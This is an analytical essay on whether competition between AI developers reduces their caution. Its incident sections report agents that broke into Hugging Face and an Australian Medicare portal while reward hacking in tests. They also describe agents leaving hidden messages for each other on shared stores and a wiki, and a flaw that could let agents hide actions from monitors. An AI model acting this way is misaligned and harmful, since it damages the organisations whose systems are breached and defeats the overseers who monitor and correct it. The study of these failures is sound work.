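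### A safety policy that refers to rivals

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped that unconditional commitment. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

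The July 2026 version sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
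| All rivals with highly capable models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay if a careless rival is close behind, although the policy still allows a pause. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues predict that a leader will take the least care in this situation. The policy is good evidence that a company expects competition to limit its caution, because the company says so itself.

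Anthropic's policy change may have made the company more candid, and it is not evidence that the company understands less. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Avoiding the declaration could have given a misleading picture of the risk. Under the new policy, the company must publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve the report.

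Competition was also only part of the reason for the change. Anthropic blamed the ambiguous tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly committed to pausing.

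### What rivals have taught each other

Competitors have also added to each other's knowledge. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own first policy in 2023, and that some companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Each could look for faults that the other had reason to overlook. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have changed the decision to release them.

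A company can also compete by understanding its models better. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic would try to profit from interpretability in industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires them. He told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability too. Customer demand gives companies a reason to study whatever customers will pay to have explained, which may not include the most dangerous behaviour.

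Companies also compete for staff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes Dario Amodei, who says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei says other companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few recruits had mentioned it. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practices to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead rivals about how much recruits care.

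Anthropic has also moved some of its own staff to safety work. It first transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 others in November 2026. These are large numbers for safety work, but we can't tell from them what share of the company's effort goes to safety, or whether that share is rising.

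Outside review is still limited. METR studied Anthropic from the inside at the company's invitation. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method behind the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms, but the company can publish its report and use the model before the reviewers finish.

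### Separating competition from other causes

Many experts believe that racing makes AI less safe. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, within five years. Assuming practical countermeasures were in place, they put five risks above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These figures summarise opinions and do not measure how competition has affected testing.

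A better clue comes from comparing what a company does alone with what it wants everyone to do. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that it also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. If the company thinks the longer wait is right for the models it has now, most of the difference is caution it gives up because of its rivals. But it may want the longer wait for more dangerous models it expects soon, and asking for a law is much easier than waiting. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company can check whether it follows its own rule.

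The size of a company's lead probably also affects how much it tests and studies its models. Amodei argued in 2025 that the United States could use part of a lead over China to work on interpretability, but that any slowdown would be nearly impossible if the two countries were level. He later said that Anthropic had used up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that now tested a model for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect to lose its lead before it finished.

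If competition shortens testing, we would expect companies to test for longer when they are further ahead. Researchers could check this by recording, for each major release, how long the company tested the model, how many people and how much computing power it used for testing, which planned tests it skipped, and how far ahead of its nearest rival it was. They would need to measure the lead when training ends, because rivals can catch up during testing. If they measured it at release, long testing would tend to go with small leads even if large leads had encouraged it. They should also compare releases from the same company that improved capability by similar amounts.

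Surprise launches by rivals would be an even better test, because a rival's launch doesn't make the model a company is already testing any safer. If companies regularly cut planned tests short after such launches, but not at other times, competition would be the likely cause.

Testers could distinguish less understanding from less caution by writing down, before each release, how many serious faults they expect users to find. Suppose a company that is well ahead of its rivals expects 10 and users find 11. If the same company expects 10 when a rival is close and users find 20, the race has probably reduced its understanding. If it correctly expects 20 and releases the model anyway, it has become less cautious. Companies might not want to publish these predictions, but independent evaluators could collect them. Amodei wants to place such evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access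 as employees.

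## Do early accidents come in time, and do rivals act on them?

A warning accident is a limited harm that reveals a danger before a larger harm of the same kind. Wildavsky's case for learning from small errors relies on such accidents, and a shared danger can restrain rivals only if they see it in time. AI companies had several accidents in 2026 that might count as warnings. All involved agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step.

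Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some that were stuck went looking for the answers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and copied four private collections of code.

About three weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

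Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that began in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later found a fourth accident, from January, in which a model read one person's private information. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests.

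| Accident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model enters an outside system | January | Anthropic, searching its records | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, searching its records | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent opens Medicare files | 18 June | OpenAI, searching its records | By 12 August | 24 September |
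| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |

The attack on Hugging Face became public before the other three, although it happened after them. Those three came early enough to serve as warnings, but even the developers involved did not yet know about them.

Most of the victims had not noticed the breaches either. Australian government systems had not detected the Medicare breach, and the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. So the cluster of reports that summer partly reflects how hard the companies were looking, and does not show that accidents had suddenly become more common.

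Such accidents are easy to miss in a casual check. Anthropic found its first three accidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. The first search left out the set of runs that contained the January accident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

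### Whether anyone expected these accidents

Researchers had described this kind of behaviour in print long before 2026. OpenAI traces the attack largely to reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls an agent in a boat-racing game a decade earlier that learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. In 2018, Danzig predicted that armed forces would lose control of complex new technologies more than once. People had predicted the general kind of harm better than its form, since neither the game nor Danzig's forecast involved agents breaking into another company.

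The developers had also taken precautions against it. OpenAI ran its hacking tests in an isolated environment because it knew the models might do something dangerous. But according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and internal use of its models, which it considered riskiest. Nobody had switched on the monitors for the tests that led to the attack.

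Anthropic made a similar mistake. It wrote afterwards that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing in it is real. Its main assumption was that the models had no internet access. The models' instructions said so, but neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had checked this carefully enough.

The setting of the Medicare accident made it harder to anticipate, because the agent had an ordinary research task and nobody had asked it to hack anything. But its behaviour was familiar. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers, as the agents at Hugging Face were.

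In most of these cases, the developers were aware of the possible harm but judged it unlikely in the places where it happened. They could have corrected that error by checking their assumptions, which is not possible for a harm that nobody has conceived of. OpenAI was surprised, however, when agents it had meant to work separately found ways to leave each other messages and share what they had learned. Its leaders did not at first understand how serious this was.

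### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the store as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity that staff traced to the message board, and they decided the test did not need to stop.

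By 4 July the agents had used the store so heavily that it failed. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders who handled the repair did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another one, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had about six weeks to act after the first sightings in late May. As before Three Mile Island, a warning did not reach the people who needed it, and OpenAI partly blames weaknesses in how staff passed on concerns. Any large organisation can have this problem, whether or not it has rivals.

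Perrow would reply that the warning stands out only in hindsight, since many of the billions of agent runs OpenAI later searched must have contained something odd. This reply is weaker here than it was for Three Mile Island, because a security tool had already flagged the activity and people had looked into it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so the comparison probably makes the monitors look better than they are. OpenAI also had protections in its public products that it did not use in the tests. In a later experiment, some of these made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. Developers leave such protections off to measure what a model can do, so the tests meant to reveal the danger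 also caused some of the harm.

### Whether small harms come first

Small accidents will usually come before large ones if they are more common. But people also need to discover them before a large one happens. Suppose small accidents happen at random at an average rate of s a month and large ones at a rate of l, and developers learn of a small accident after a delay of d months. The chance that they learn of one before the first large accident is

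s/(s + l) × e^(−l × d).

The first part is the chance that a small accident happens before a large one. The second is the chance that no large accident happens during the delay.

The table assumes one small accident every two months on average. The accident rates are only illustrations, but the delays are roughly those for Hugging Face, for the Medicare breach to become public, and for Anthropic to find its January accident.

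| Delay before people learn of a small accident | A large accident every 20 months on average | A large accident every 4 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 89 percent | 61 percent |
| 3 months | 78 percent | 31 percent |
| 7 months | 64 percent | 12 percent |

Delay matters much more when large accidents are frequent. If more capable systems make large accidents more frequent, a delay that was tolerable for one generation of models could be too long for the next. The time a developer needs to fix the problem adds to the delay.

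The accidents of 2026 can't fully test whether small harms precede large ones, because all of them were small compared with the disasters in the formal models. OpenAI's case fits the claim on a smaller scale. Its agents first left notes and reached the internet without permission, then broke into another company. The attack on Hugging Face was also the latest of the four accidents in the table and probably the most serious. But the most serious accident would come last a quarter of the time even if seriousness had nothing to do with timing.

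Looking backwards makes the claim seem stronger, because after a serious accident people search for smaller ones like it, and in billions of runs they will probably find some. A fairer test would start with the small accidents and count how many led to something worse. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If researchers could examine all those cases, they could find out whether the warning signs at Hugging Face were unusual or routine.

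The claim also depends on what counts as the same kind of harm. People can learn from the traces left by an agent that cheats clumsily. Karnofsky worried about a system that would behave well until people could no longer stop it, and such a system might not cause any small accidents first. People could therefore infer little about that danger from a good record of catching clumsy agents.

A large accident would count against the claim if a thorough search of earlier records found no smaller accident of the same kind. People would have to agree beforehand on how similar two accidents must be to count as the same kind, since almost any two AI failures have something in common. If small accidents were frequent but seldom led to larger ones, the claim could still be true, but each small accident would be less useful as a warning.

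### What the companies stopped, and for how long

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, but continued other research.

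Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of its own accidents. It then paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features.

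In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and again paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found.

| What the company paused | How long | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Monitoring of training and tests in which its stronger models use tools |
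| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Some still paused at the end of August, awaiting review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | At most a month, ending on 1 October | Training without internet access |

Some of these changes are expensive to keep. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company could weaken such a safeguard when a rival catches up, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

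At the end of August, Anthropic also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" to slow the whole industry. Amodei made a similar case in September, and he also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Under Fudenberg and Koh's models, we would expect this from a firm that fears the danger but doesn't trust its rivals to slow down with it.

The US government's response has not required anyone to slow down. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an agreement known as the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was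 also considering whether to make it binding.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December officials and companies agreed on two deadlines. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls include measures to stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly, as happened at Hugging Face. They are due more than six months after that attack.

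### Whether the accidents slowed the race

The two companies slowed down after seeing harm, which is evidence for the fifth account. Anthropic's response is particularly useful because a rival's accident led it to look for its own. It then told the public within a week, although most victims had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet longer.

But the pauses had other causes besides the accidents. OpenAI said it paused for two weeks because of the attack and because early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Its agents had also broken into its own research systems, so it had to stop some work to repair them, as even a company that cared only about winning would have done. A pause that outlasts the repairs, or a slowdown by a company that has had no accident, would be better evidence of restraint. By early September only OpenAI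 and Anthropic had revealed pauses (Nolan, 2026), and both had had accidents.

The pauses were also short. A two-week pause would add less than 3 percent to the 18 months that racing laboratories take in Gan's model, while the model's common rule would add more than four years. A brief pause can still be worthwhile if a company uses it to fix a serious fault, but it gives slower safety research little time to catch up. Despite the new controls, OpenAI had another escape within about two months of the first, though it seems to have contained that one sooner.

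Seeing a harm also did not always lead to a pause. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, when only people inside the company knew about the problem. The company took much stronger action in July, after Hugging Face had discovered the attack. Either the publicity or the damage, which was far greater by then, may explain the difference.

### Accidents that outsiders never hear about

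All these pauses were voluntary, and the companies chose most of what the public learned about the accidents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, using an address for public tips that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after that email.

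Six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect other organisations go onto a slower track for security reasons. A good reason for the delay is that announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it could help criminals. But it also means that the accidents most relevant to outsiders can take the longest to become public.

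In another case, outside researchers found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German-language wiki, which the agents had turned into a message board. According to Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters reported it. OpenAI replied that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour.

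Outside investigators have also seen only part of the record. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reports. That period includes the attack but leaves out May and June, when staff missed the earlier warnings. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from before and after its accidents and speak to employees, who could share confidential information. This should make it easier to tell why nobody noticed the accidents for so long.

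An accident can also change what a developer believes about its own systems. In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour. In September, after studying them further, it found that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly, and it admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Under the first interpretation, the fix would have been to close a connection, but under the second the company also needs to change how it trains its models.

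The claim that racers slow down when they see harm would be wrong if companies that learned of serious accidents kept training and releasing models at the same pace. It would also be wrong if they made up the lost time by cutting later tests, or dropped the new safeguards once a rival caught up. If they paused only after outsiders discovered an accident, they would be reacting more to exposure than to the danger itself. Auditors could check this by comparing how companies responded to public and private accidents that did similar damage, if the companies shared the private records.
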